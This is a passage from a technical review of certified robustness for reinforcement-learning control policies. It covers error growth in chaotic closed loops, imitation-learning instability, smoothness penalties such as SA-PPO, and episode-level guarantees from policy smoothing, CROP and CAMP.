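The growth of a rounding error may be physically meaningful even though the error itself is not. Suppose each impact in a pile of cubes multiplies a deviation by ten, both in reality and in the simulator. A rounding error of 6 nanometres, typical of single precision at a distance of 10 cm, grows to a centimetre in about six impacts. A person stacking real cubes by hand might misplace one by 0.1 mm, and that error grows to a centimetre in two impacts. If the simulated growth rate is right, real trials separate sooner than simulated ones that start from identical states.

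The growth may instead come from the solver. If it stops before finding the correct forces, the order of the contacts can determine which way a box tips, an effect that may have no counterpart in reality.

To distinguish physical sensitivity from numerical artefacts, one could shift a cube by, say, 0.1 mm and measure how fast the runs separate. This shift is so much larger than a rounding error that rounding would hardly affect the first few impacts. One could then repeat the test with smaller time steps, more solver iterations and double precision. If the runs separated at the same rate, that rate would come from the modelled physics. If they separated more slowly as the solver became more accurate, part of the original rate would be a numerical artefact.

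Comparing simulation with reality also requires repeated real trials. Zhang and colleagues had 16, but they report how far the pooled simulated results were from the pooled real ones, not how much the real trials differed from each other. Their results therefore can't show whether a spread of 4 or 5 cm between simulated copies is realistic. The spread between real trials would also include differences in how they placed the ball and cubes, so they would have to measure the starting positions before they could estimate how fast the real cubes separate.

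## What a bound on each action implies about the outcome

A certificate for continuous actions usually allows deviations far larger than a rounding error, and it allows a new one at every control step. The closed loop enlarges or shrinks each deviation, and the next one adds to what remains of the earlier ones. A simple model of this process shows when the certificate rules out a change of outcome.

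### Adding up the deviations

Suppose two runs start from the same state, one with perfect sensors and one with sensor errors. Let e(t) be the distance between their states after t steps. If each step multiplies the existing distance by at most exp(λ), and the sensor error changes the action by at most η, then

e(t+1) ≤ exp(λ) · e(t) + bη,

where b is how far a unit change in the action moves the next state. The distance is at most bη after one step and bη(1 + exp(λ)) after two. After T steps, the sum is

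e(T) ≤ bη · (exp(λT) − 1) / (exp(λ) − 1).

If the right-hand side stays below the outcome margin, the sensor errors can't change the outcome. The table uses b = 0.01, a margin of 0.1 and an episode of 100 steps. These values are illustrative and don't come from a particular robot.

| λ per step | Upper limit on e(100) | Largest η that settles the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 512,000 · η | 0.0000002 |
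| 0 | 1.0 · η | 0.1 |
| −0.16 | 0.068 · η | 1.5 |

If motor commands run from −1 to 1, a certificate with η = 1.5 rules out little more than a complete reversal, but that is enough in the contracting loop. In the expanding loop, a certificate a million times stricter would still not be enough. Albool and Shoukry reached 0.0455 for HalfCheetah, which is about 30 times smaller than the bound that suffices in the contracting loop but over 200,000 times too large for the expanding loop.

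The two loops also differ in which actions matter most. At λ = 0.16, the first ten actions account for about 80 per cent of the limit on the final distance, because their effects have the most time to grow. At λ = −0.16, the last ten account for the same share, because the effects of earlier actions have mostly decayed by the end.

### Why the average rate is not enough

The model assumes that no single step enlarges a deviation by more than a factor of exp(λ). A Lyapunov exponent is an average growth rate, which single steps can exceed, so using a measured exponent as λ illustrates the bound but does not prove it for the robot it was measured on.

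Suppose a stride has ten steps that expand deviations at a rate of 0.16, followed by ten that contract them at a rate of 0.30. The average rate is −0.07, so the formula gives a limit on η of about 0.68 for any number of strides. Adding up the deviations over the actual sequence gives a peak distance of 0.54η at the end of each expanding phase. The true limit on η is therefore about 0.18, and the limit from the average rate is almost four times too high.

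The model also leaves out the sudden jump in distance when a foot catches on a stair in only one of the runs.

### Which states the certificate has to cover

The calculation compares each action in the disturbed run with the one the policy would have chosen at the same state without sensor error, so it needs a certificate at every state that run might visit. Any correction by the policy is then part of λ. A certificate around a state of the undisturbed run must have a radius that also covers the distance between the runs. It compares the action with the one taken in the undisturbed run, so the resulting bound does not account for the policy correcting that distance.

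In the earlier system s(t+1) = 1.1 · s(t) + a(t), a policy with slope −0.6 halves deviations at each step. With certificates at the visited states, the distance from the undisturbed episode never exceeds 2η. With certificates that only keep each action within η of the undisturbed one, the bound on that distance after 100 steps is about 138,000η, although the policy and the physics are the same.

In a contracting loop, the certificate only has to cover a narrow tube of states around the undisturbed run. For λ = −0.16 and η = 0.0455, the tube needs a radius of about 0.003. If the disturbed run is inside the tube at one step, the certificate and the contraction together keep it inside at the next. In an expanding loop, the tube has to widen by at least 17 per cent a step, so it soon contains states with very different postures and contacts.

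### Three meanings of "nearly uninformative"

Someone who calls a certificate nearly uninformative about a chaotic episode could mean that its guarantee is vacuous, that an attacker who stays within its limits can still cause a failure, or that its size does not predict failures, and each of these claims needs different evidence.

The guarantee is vacuous if the upper limit on the distance exceeds the margin. At λ = 0.16, this happens for any η above 0.0000002. But the upper limit assumes that every deviation points in the worst direction, so the real robot may never come close to failing.

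To show that an attacker can cause a failure, one has to find sensor errors that produce it through the real physics. If one attack fails, a better one may still exist. Large changes in the action are not necessarily the most harmful. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) compares an attack that changes each action as much as possible with one that learns by trial and error to lower the return. Against an ordinary PPO policy on Walker2d, the average return was 2,869 under the first attack and 1,086 under the second. On HalfCheetah it was 1,836 and −660, where a negative return means that the robot ran backwards. The learned attack steers the robot by choosing a new error at every step, so its success is not evidence of chaos.

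Showing that certificate size doesn't predict outcomes requires many policies or episodes, with η or the certified radius and the outcome recorded for each. A guarantee can be vacuous while its size still predicts failures quite well. Results from Atari games suggest that certificate size predicts outcomes only loosely. On RoadRunner, one of Zhang and colleagues' agents kept its full return of about 44,700 points under attack, although only 47.5 per cent of its actions had a certificate. Wu and colleagues found that agents with the same return under attack can have very different certificates.

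### A bound that ignores the growth rate

For policies that draw their actions at random, there is a bound that holds at any λ. Let D be the total variation distance between the policy's action distributions with and without the sensor error, which is the largest difference in the probability they assign to any set of actions. Zhang and colleagues bounded the loss of return by a constant times the largest D at any state. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, corrected the constant and replaced the largest D with an average over the states of undisturbed runs:

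loss of expected return ≤ 2R / (1 − γ)² · (average D),

where R is the largest absolute reward and γ the discount factor.

One can derive the bound by giving both runs the same random numbers, arranged so that at any state their actions differ with probability D. The runs are identical until their actions first differ. After that, the bound uses the greatest possible loss, so it doesn't depend on how quickly the runs separate.

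This pessimism makes the bound useful only for very small action differences. For γ = 0.99 the constant is 20,000R, but two discounted returns can never differ by more than 200R, so the bound is uninformative unless D averages less than 0.01. If the policy adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to a single motor command, D is about 0.4 times the shift in the average command divided by σ, so the bound is informative only if the shift is less than about 2.5 per cent of σ. For a deterministic policy, D jumps to 1 as soon as the command changes at all, which makes the bound uninformative.

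### Small action errors in imitation learning

Action errors can also come from imitation learning, in which a policy learns from recordings of an expert and its actions usually differ slightly from the expert's. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved how badly such errors can accumulate when the learner can't practise in the environment and doesn't know its physics.

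They call a system stable if the effects of different starting states and different actions die out exponentially. After t steps, the distance between two runs has to be at most

C · ρᵗ · (initial distance) + Σ C · ρ^(t−k) · (difference between the actions at step k),

with ρ below 1 and the sum running over the steps so far. This is the growth model with λ = ln ρ, plus a constant C that allows deviations to grow temporarily. If the learned policy's own closed loop is stable in this sense, and the policy has Lipschitz bound L, then its extra cost is at most C(2 + L)/(1 − ρ) times its total action error on the expert's states. The multiplier doesn't grow with the length of the episode.

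But the learner's loop can be unstable even if the expert's is stable. The main theorem constructs problems in which the physics is stable when no one acts and also under the expert's control. A learner can match the expert's actions on the recorded states to within a small error ε. Yet for every learning method that produces smooth policies whose randomness does not depend on the state, there is a case in which the extra cost over H steps is at least a constant times

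min(1.05^H · ε, ceiling),

where the ceiling depends on how smooth the policy is. The factor 1.05^H is about 130 after 100 steps and 17,000 after 200.

The proof relies on two systems that look identical in the recordings. In both, the state near the target has two coordinates, x and y, and the expert's recordings there always have x = 0, so the learner never sees how the expert corrects a deviation in x. A learner might copy the expert's response to y and respond to a deviation in x with the action a · x. With one choice of the parameters, each step then multiplies the deviation by a + 1.5 in one system and by a − 0.875 in the other. The expert uses a = −1.5 in the first system and a = 0.875 in the second, which removes the deviation in one step. The best single value for both systems, a ≈ −0.31, enlarges the deviation by 19 per cent a step in either one. The first small deviation in x comes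 from another region, where the expert's action is a complicated function that the learner can only approximate.

The result is worse if the physics is unstable without control. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that the loss in performance can then grow as 2^H · ε, up to a fixed ceiling. This holds for any learning method, even if the policy is randomized or uses past states. An error of one in a million can grow to the scale of that ceiling in about 20 steps. For an episode of 100 steps, the theorem requires a state with at least 43 dimensions.

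Both theorems are about worst cases, so they don't establish that a particular robot behaves this way. They also compare two policies, whereas a certificate compares one policy's actions with and without sensor errors. In both settings, though, small action errors along recorded runs do not determine how the loop responds to a deviation from those runs.

### Ways to avoid exponential growth

A one-number example shows why unusual policies can escape the theorem for stable physics. Suppose x(t+1) = ±1.2 · x(t) + a(t), where the learner does not know the sign. Near zero, any smooth policy has a nearly constant slope k, so it multiplies deviations by k + 1.2 or k − 1.2. At least one of these has a magnitude of 1.2 or more. Simchowitz and colleagues describe several policies that avoid the problem:

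- A policy can alternate between the actions −1.2x and 1.2x. One of them cancels the deviation completely, and the wrong one enlarges it only once, by a factor of 2.4.
- It can choose between these two actions at random. The chance that the deviation survives halves at each step, but in the rare unlucky runs it becomes very large.
- It can remember how x responded to earlier actions and work out the sign.
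- It can switch between the two actions according to the size of x, with the switches closer and closer together near zero, so that the policy isn't smooth there.

When the physics is stable without control, the policy can also carry out several actions between observations, which is called action chunking. The system's stability then shrinks deviations during each chunk. In a simulation of the difficult construction, ordinary imitation accumulated large errors. Diffusion Policy did better, and chunks of four or eight actions improved it further. For ordinary imitation, the error on held-out recordings, which is the usual measure of progress, kept falling during training while the policy performed worse when run.

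Better data also helps. If the expert's recordings are spread out enough around each state and both policies are smooth, ordinary imitation falls short of the expert by an amount that grows only in proportion to H. The recordings then contain the expert's corrections, including the response to x that was missing from the difficult problem. A learner that knows the physics could instead consider only policies that make the loop stable.

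### When a certificate does settle the outcome

Even when the loop is expanding, a bound on each action may give a useful guarantee over a short period. With λ = 0.16, b = 0.01 and a margin of 0.1, an η of 0.0455 is enough for 22 steps, or 1.1 seconds at HalfCheetah's control rate. That could be long enough for a single landing or the last moments before a gripper closes. If the next phase contracts strongly, as when fingers squeeze an object into place, the deviation shrinks again before the next expansion.

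With discrete actions, deterministic physics and a certificate at every visited state, the two runs are identical, so λ doesn't matter. If the actions differ only rarely, the extra cost is still limited. Simchowitz and colleagues bound it by the largest possible cost times the sum, over all steps, of the probability of choosing a different action. If that probability is 0.0001 at each of 1,000 steps, the extra cost is at most 10 per cent of the maximum. This argument fails for continuous actions, because a learner can come very close to the expert's action at every state and still almost never match it exactly.

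Chaos can also be harmless when the outcome depends only on whether the state leaves a safe set. Suppose an episode of the earlier one-number example, s(t+1) = (1 − s(t)) · a(t) with a = θs, fails if s leaves the interval from 0 to 1. With θ = 3.9 the motion is chaotic, with λ about 0.5. If s starts anywhere between 0.05 and 0.98 and each action deviates by up to 0.01, s stays between about 0.04 and 0.99 forever. The certificate therefore rules out failure in an episode of any length, even though the growth model implies that it is vacuous after a few steps.

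With θ = 4, the attractor reaches the edges of the interval. If s comes close enough to 0.5, a tiny deviation in the action pushes the next value above 1, and the state then diverges. The two systems have similar exponents, but only the first has a gap between the attractor and the edges of the interval.

Engineers can prove safety without estimating λ by choosing a set of safe states and checking that, from each state in the set, every action within η of the policy's choice keeps the system in the set. The same check then applies at every step. For a walking robot, however, they would have to find such a set in a state space with many dimensions and model the robot's contacts accurately enough to check it.

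### Smooth policies under attack

Several groups have trained policies to change their actions less when observations are wrong, then measured the return under attack. Zhang and colleagues' method, SA-PPO, adds a penalty to PPO for the largest change in action that an allowed sensor error can cause. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* tested it with six kinds of attack, including hundreds of separately trained attackers. The table gives average returns with no attack and under the most damaging attack.

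| Robot | PPO, no attack | PPO, worst attack | SA-PPO, no attack | SA-PPO, worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,167 | 636 | 3,705 | 1,076 |
| Walker2d | 4,472 | 1,086 | 4,487 | 2,908 |
| Ant | 5,687 | −872 | 4,292 | 2,511 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,117 | −660 | 3,632 | 3,028 |

The smoother policy kept more return under attack on all four robots. Without an attack, its return was no lower on Walker2d but was halved on HalfCheetah. The researchers trained 21 policies for each entry and reported the one with median robustness, so these results are not flukes of a single training run.

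Zhang and colleagues also provide one of the few comparisons that include η. They added a similar penalty to DDPG, a training method for deterministic policies. On all five tasks tested, the proven limit on the change in action became a few times smaller and the return under the strongest attack rose. The return rose from 790 to 1,986 on Walker2d and from 142 to 1,820 on Ant. Smaller η therefore went with better outcomes, at least when the same training method produced both policies.

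Results with random noise are similar. *Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing* (2026) tested smoother policies on Hopper, a swimming robot and a double pendulum, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.01 in the observations. Its method made the actions smoother in every case and improved performance in all but one set-up on Hopper.

Smoothness looks less reliable on its own in the most extensive recent test. Andam and colleagues ran 2,328 attackers against each method on each of three robots. They tested the smoothness penalty alone and combined with two other methods. Radial trains the policy on a worst-case version of its usual objective, and WocaR-RL favours actions that remain good under attack. Each entry gives the return without an attack, followed by the lowest average under the three kinds of attack.

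| Training | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothness penalty | 4,903 / 3,796 | 3,555 / 1,129 | 6,129 / 401 |
| Penalty with adjusted weight | 4,983 / 4,802 | 2,276 / 1,074 | 5,763 / 3,866 |
| Radial | 4,054 / 4,028 | 3,487 / 859 | 3,114 / 543 |
| Radial and penalty | 5,272 / 4,614 | 2,877 / 1,054 | 4,588 / 3,977 |
| WocaR-RL | 5,666 / −89 | 3,317 / 596 | 6,403 / 185 |
| WocaR-RL and penalty | 4,786 / 4,397 | 3,147 / 1,151 | 4,800 / 4,444 |

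Adding the penalty to another method raised the worst return in all six comparisons. With the penalty alone, however, the Walker2d policy lost 93 per cent of its return under attack, averaging 401. The standard deviation was about 2,100, so some episodes evidently went far better than average. Adjusting the penalty's weight during training raised the worst return to 3,866, which suggests the fixed weight was badly chosen. Andam and colleagues report one selected policy per entry, so luck in training may explain some of the differences.

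The benefit of smoothing also seems to depend on the task. According to *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025), it makes relatively little difference on Hopper and Walker, where the sensor errors are small, but is essential on Ant, whose state has 111 numbers.

### Why the correlation is not a guarantee

A smoothness penalty can change both η and the whole gait. The HalfCheetah trained with SA-PPO earned about half as much as the ordinary one even without an attack, so it probably ran more slowly, and a slower gait may be harder to disrupt. Training can produce such a gait without penalising changes in the action. Li, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, trained policies directly against the strongest attacker they could find. On Ant, the resulting policy earned 1,709 without an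 attack, about a third of the ordinary policy's 5,381. Under the worst attack it still earned 1,648, while the ordinary policy fell to −3,107.

Reducing η can even increase the deviation in the state. Suppose that s(t+1) = 1.1 · s(t) + a(t) and the policy is a = −k · (s + δ), with a sensor error δ of up to 0.1. For k = 0.6, η is 0.06 and a constant error of 0.1 holds the state 0.12 away from zero. For k = 0.2, η is 0.02, but the same error holds the state 0.2 away because the policy also corrects more weakly. At k = 0.1, the policy no longer reduces the deviation. If the outcome margin were 0.15, the policy with k = 0.2 would fail despite having a smaller η than the policy with k = 0.6, which would stay within the margin.

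*Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* reports a similar limit in its experiments. On Hopper, robustness stopped improving as the penalty increased, and the largest penalty cut the return without an attack to 1,436. A policy with memory, trained against a learned attacker without the penalty, did better than SA-PPO on Hopper and Walker2d. On Ant, its return under attack was only 716, but adding a smoothness penalty raised this to 3,765.

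The returns under attack are also only the lowest found so far. On Ant, the strongest attack from 2020 left the ordinary policy with a return of 268, but the learned attack of 2021 reduced it to −872. A stronger attack could lower the smooth policies' returns as well, since none of these experiments proves a minimum return for the whole episode.

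## Certificates on the return of a whole episode

One can prove a lower limit on the return of a whole episode without tracking deviations through the physics. In a method Kumar and colleagues call policy smoothing, the robot adds random noise to its own observations, so its episodes vary even without an attack. An attacker who introduces errors that are small compared with this noise can only slightly change how often each kind of episode occurs. The bound holds for any Lyapunov exponent.

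### Policy smoothing step by step

Suppose a walking robot succeeds if it stays upright for 1,000 steps. The certificate takes five steps.

1. At every control step, the robot adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each number it observes. It then takes the action that its policy gives for the noisy observation. Engineers usually train the policy with the same noise.
2. The engineers run many episodes without an attack and count the successes. Kumar and colleagues ran 10,000.
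3. They allow for sampling error. After 9,050 successes in 10,000 episodes, for example, they can be 95 per cent confident that the true success rate p is at least 0.9.
4. They choose a total budget B for the attacker's errors over the whole episode, where B² is the sum of the squared sizes of the errors δ(t).
5. The probability of success under any attack within the budget is then at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ),

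where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

With p = 0.9, σ = 0.2 and B = 0.2, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 1.28 and B/σ is 1, so the guaranteed success rate is Φ(0.28) ≈ 0.61. The table lists it for other values.

| B/σ | 90% without attack | 99% without attack | 99.9% without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 78% | 97% | 99.5% |
| 1 | 61% | 91% | 98% |
| 2 | 24% | 63% | 86% |
| 3 | 4% | 25% | 54% |

The same formula gives a lower bound on the average return. In CartPole, the return is the number of steps a pole stays upright on a cart, up to 200. If p(t) is the probability that the pole is still up at step t, the average return under attack is at least the sum of Φ(Φ⁻¹(p(t)) − B/σ) over the 200 steps. In other tasks, the bound comes from applying the formula to the probability that the return exceeds each threshold and adding up the results over all thresholds.

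### Attackers that adapt during the episode

When smoothing is applied to a single image, the noisy copies form a bell-shaped cloud around the image, and an attack shifts the cloud without changing its shape. The overlap between the original and shifted clouds limits how much the probability of any result can change.

During an episode, however, the attacker can react to the noise. If the robot's first action shows that the noise has made it lean left, the attacker can push it further left at the next step, and otherwise save the budget for later. The second error then depends on the first noise sample, so the distribution of attacked observations is no longer a shifted copy of the original.

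Kumar and colleagues therefore needed a new proof. They first show that an attacker gains nothing by acting at random. They then adapt the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result in statistics, to find the definition of success whose probability falls most under a given attack. Among all definitions under which success has probability p without the attack, this one counts the episodes that the attack makes least likely relative to their original probability.

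The rest of the proof works backwards from the last error. Once everything before a given step is fixed, the remaining noise is again an ordinary Gaussian. In the worst case, the attack's effect depends only on how far it shifts this noise, so the attacker could use the remaining budget one step earlier with the same effect. Repeating this argument moves the whole budget to the first number of the first observation. Success then means that a single noise value stays below σΦ⁻¹(p) after the attack shifts it up by B, and the formula above gives the probability of this.

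The bound can't be improved without further assumptions about the environment, because a one-step game attains it if the robot wins exactly when the first noisy number is below the threshold.

### Why the bound survives chaos

The probability of an episode is a product of two kinds of factor: the probability of each new state given everything that has happened so far, and the probability density of each noisy observation. The attack changes only the observation densities, so the state probabilities, which describe the physics, cancel when one divides the probability of an episode with the attack by its probability without it. The bound therefore holds even if the physics jumps at a contact or enlarges deviations by 17 per cent a step.

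A single run can still be extremely sensitive. Repeating a run with exactly the same noise but adding a tiny attack might turn a walk into a fall, while the same attack might turn a fall into a walk in another run. The bound limits only the net change in the success rate. A chaotic system's long-run averages can be predictable for a different reason, which is that the system's own motion produces steady statistics.

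The environment may also be random. Rounding differences between runs on a GPU would undermine an exact step-by-step guarantee, but here their effect is included in p. Starting states may vary too, as long as they come from the same distribution in the test episodes and in the robot's actual use. The bound doesn't cover pushes, a change in friction or the difference between a simulator and a real robot. Measuring p on a real machine with 10,000 episodes of 50 seconds each would take nearly six days of continuous running.

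### The price of the guarantee

The budget covers the whole episode. If an attacker spreads B = 0.2 evenly over 1,000 steps, each error is only 0.2/√1,000 ≈ 0.006.

For comparison, Albool and Shoukry's per-step certificate for HalfCheetah allows an error of 0.05 in each of the 17 standardised observations. Over 1,000 steps, errors of that size require a budget B of about 6.5. Keeping B/σ at 1 would then take noise more than six times as large as the ordinary variation in the robot's observations, and the robot could hardly run with that much noise. However, the required noise grows only with the square root of the number of steps, while deviations in an expanding loop grow exponentially.

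More noise improves the guarantee only if the robot still succeeds often enough. In the example with p = 0.9, doubling σ to 0.4 would raise the guarantee from 61 to 78 per cent if the success rate without an attack stayed the same. But if the extra noise made the robot fall so often that it succeeded in fewer than 78 per cent of episodes, the guarantee would drop below 61 per cent. In the experiments in *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a larger σ made policies more robust, but too large a σ lowered their reward.

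The guarantee applies to the noisy policy and does not cover the same network running without noise. Wang and colleagues, who developed CAMP, note that the certified return is significantly lower than the return the same agent can earn without noise. Better training can recover part of the loss. Sun and colleagues compared measured returns, not guaranteed ones, under the strongest attack. They report that their smoothed agents earned 2.52 times as much as the best earlier smoothed agents with discrete actions, and 1.80 times as much with continuous actions.

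A guaranteed success rate of 61 per cent allows up to 39 per cent of episodes to fail, and nobody can tell in advance which ones. This risk may be acceptable for a machine that sorts parcels, but not for one that carries people.

### Results on four tasks

Kumar and colleagues tested policy smoothing on CartPole, a single round of Pong lasting about 100 steps, 250 steps of Freeway, and Mountain Car. In Mountain Car, a weak car has 999 steps to climb out of a valley, and its acceleration is a continuous action. The formula applies to continuous actions without change because it doesn't depend on the type of action.

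In CartPole and the single round of Pong, the smoothed agents' guaranteed average return was higher than an undefended agent's measured return under attack. The smoothed agents did much better than their guarantees when attacked. The attack may have been weak, or these tasks may be far less sensitive to attack than the worst case the guarantees cover.

The method failed on a full game of Pong, which continues until one player has scored 21 points. The guaranteed return was no longer better than the undefended agent's return under attack. Kumar and colleagues explain that the bound allows for an environment in which any error reduces all later rewards as much as possible. In Pong, each round depends only loosely on the one before, so an early mistake has little effect on the rest of the game. The bound would have the same weakness for a robot with a stable gait. It holds in chaotic loops because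 it assumes the worst case for every loop, so it is no tighter for a loop that corrects its deviations.

For the Atari tests, Kumar and colleagues used versions of the games that add random "stickiness" to the agent's choice of actions. In a deterministic game, an agent could memorise a winning sequence of actions and ignore the screen, which would make it perfectly robust to observation errors. The soft hand that rotated a cube without sensors worked this way.

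### CROP's two ways to bound the return

In *CROP*, Wu and colleagues limit the error at each step to ε instead of setting a budget for the whole episode, so the errors over H steps have a total size of at most ε√H. CROP's global smoothing adds noise as policy smoothing does and gives two bounds.

One bound concerns the average return. If returns range from J_min to J_max, the attack can lower the average by at most

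√(2/π) · (J_max − J_min) · ε√H/σ.

For a task that ends in success (1) or failure (0), with a success rate of 0.9 and ε√H = σ, this bound guarantees a success rate of only 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1, compared with 0.61 from Kumar and colleagues' formula. Wu and colleagues themselves consider this bound too loose for practical use.

Their other bound guarantees that the median return under attack is at least as high as a lower percentile of the returns without an attack, given by Φ(−ε√H/σ). When ε√H = σ, this is the 16th percentile. For larger errors, the percentile eventually becomes too low to estimate, and the bound can't be used. With 10,000 episodes and 95 per cent confidence, this happens when ε√H exceeds about 3.4σ.

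Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their proof requires a noise sequence known beforehand, so it doesn't cover an attacker that adapts. Kumar and colleagues' theorem extends the percentile bound to such an attacker if we set B = ε√H and define success as a return above the percentile in question.

Local search instead builds on the per-step certificates for discrete actions. At each state, it computes a series of radii. If the error is below the first radius, the agent can take only the best action, if it is below the second, only one of the best two, and so on.

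1. With ε = 0, only one trajectory is possible, and its return is the guarantee.
2. The search raises ε to the smallest value at which some action on a known trajectory could change.
3. It simulates the new branch to the end, and also follows any further branches that the same ε makes possible.
4. The lowest return among all these trajectories is the guarantee for that ε. The search then returns to step 2.

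The result guarantees a minimum return for every episode from the chosen starting state, not just a minimum average, even against attackers that adapt. It allows an error of size ε at every step without the √H penalty. The bound can also be tight, since an actual attack lowered the return exactly to the guaranteed value over a wide range of error sizes.

The number of branches limits the method. If an attacker can choose between two actions at each of 20 steps in an episode, there are about a million possible trajectories, and at 40 steps there are about a trillion. The search can merge branches that reach the same state, because it needs to explore that state only once. If rewards are never negative, it can also abandon a branch whose return has reached the lowest total found so far. In a chaotic loop with continuous states, two branches will rarely reach exactly the same state, so merging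 would save little work.

Wu and colleagues state that the search takes exponential time in the worst case and doesn't suit long episodes or large action sets. It also needs a deterministic environment that can return to an earlier state. A simulator may meet these requirements, but a real robot can't.

As with per-step certificates, sampling errors add up over the states. If the chance of error is 1 per cent at each of 100 states where an attack is possible, confidence in the whole guarantee is only 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37 per cent.

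Wu and colleagues tested their methods on Pong, Freeway, CartPole and Highway, a simple driving simulator. The guarantees were much stronger on Freeway than on Pong. On Pong, the local search could guarantee a return above zero only with little smoothing noise and for a small range of errors.

### Training for a better guarantee

CAMP changes the training but not the certificate. Wang and colleagues train a network to widen the gap between its estimated values for the best and second-best actions, which enlarges the per-step radii. Adding this goal directly to the usual training made the network overestimate the values, so they train a second network in the ordinary way and make the main network imitate its choices while widening the gap.

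They then certified the agents by policy smoothing, using 10,000 episodes for each. The tasks were CartPole, Highway and the Atari games Freeway, Bank Heist and Pong (a single round). The largest gain came in a version of CartPole where the agent sees the last five observations. With σ = 0.4, CAMP doubled the certified return for budgets between 0.2 and 1.0, compared with training on noisy observations alone. Spread evenly over 200 steps, a budget of 1.0 allows an error of about 0.07 per step. Training with CAMP took roughly twice as long on most tasks.

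CAMP's gains were smaller on the Atari games, where the budgets are also tiny. In Pong, its advantage was clearest for budgets of up to 63.75 on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. Spread evenly over 100 frames of 7,056 pixels each, a budget of 63.75 would change each pixel by less than a tenth of one brightness level.

CAMP's results also show why certifying the whole episode helps. In 10,000 games of CartPole, the smallest gap between the top two action values was at most about 0.0002 for every CAMP agent, and zero for agents trained in other ways. A very small error could probably have changed the action at some states. Step-by-step proofs would have failed there, but policy smoothing still gave a useful bound on the return.

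### Guarantees that penalise bad episodes

An average can hide a few disastrous episodes. Li and colleagues therefore derive bounds on a risk-sensitive measure of the return R,

(1/β) · ln E[exp(βR)], with β < 0,

where E is the average over episodes. For small β, this is roughly the average return minus |β|/2 times the variance. Suppose a robot earns 1 in 90 per cent of episodes and 0 in the rest. Its average is 0.9, but the measure gives 0.87 for β = −0.6 and 0.45 for β = −5.

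To find the bound, Li and colleagues consider every distribution of episodes within a certain statistical distance of the attack-free distribution. The distance depends on B/σ and is large enough to cover any allowed attack. Finding the worst distribution in this set reduces to an optimisation over two numbers.

The derivation assumes that the attacker disturbs only the first observation. Li and colleagues justify this by pointing out that the first error affects everything that follows, but that doesn't prove that later errors are no worse. Kumar and colleagues derive, rather than assume, that the attacker puts the whole budget into the first observation. Their theorem could fill the gap, because it bounds the probability that the return exceeds each threshold, and one can compute the risk-sensitive measure from these probabilities.

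Li and colleagues tested agents on Lunar Lander with σ = 0.05, on CartPole with σ = 0.2, and on a machine-maintenance problem with σ = 0.5. They considered budgets of up to 1 on Lunar Lander, but most budgets in that range are too large for a useful guarantee. A budget of 0.1 on this task already reduces a success rate of 90 per cent to a guaranteed 24 per cent under Kumar and colleagues' formula.

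Training with moderate risk aversion generally raised the certified bounds, especially for larger budgets. On Lunar Lander, when evaluated on the plain average, the bound rose as the β used in training went from −0.3 to −0.7, then fell at −0.8. The maintenance problem suggests why. A repair costs 2 before the machine breaks down and 5 afterwards. A risk-averse agent makes repairs earlier, which leaves a wider margin if it misreads the machine's condition, but an agent that is too cautious wastes money on unnecessary repairs.

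### Walking and grasping

Kumar, Wu, Wang, Li and their colleagues used no tasks that involve walking or handling objects. Lunar Lander comes closest, since it ends with a touchdown, but most of the episode is free flight. Sun and colleagues applied smoothing to a simulated walker, and the limits on single actions described earlier come from that work.

The theorem would apply to a walking robot without modification. The guarantee's usefulness would depend on how often the robot stays upright with the noise added. If it succeeded in 99 per cent of episodes with σ = 0.2, an attacker with a budget of 0.2 could not reduce its success rate below 91 per cent. The robot may tolerate noise less well near contact, when a foot that is a few millimetres too low can catch on a stair. Reducing the noise just before contact might prevent some falls, but the attacker could then concentrate its errors on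 those time steps, where a smaller σ gives less protection.
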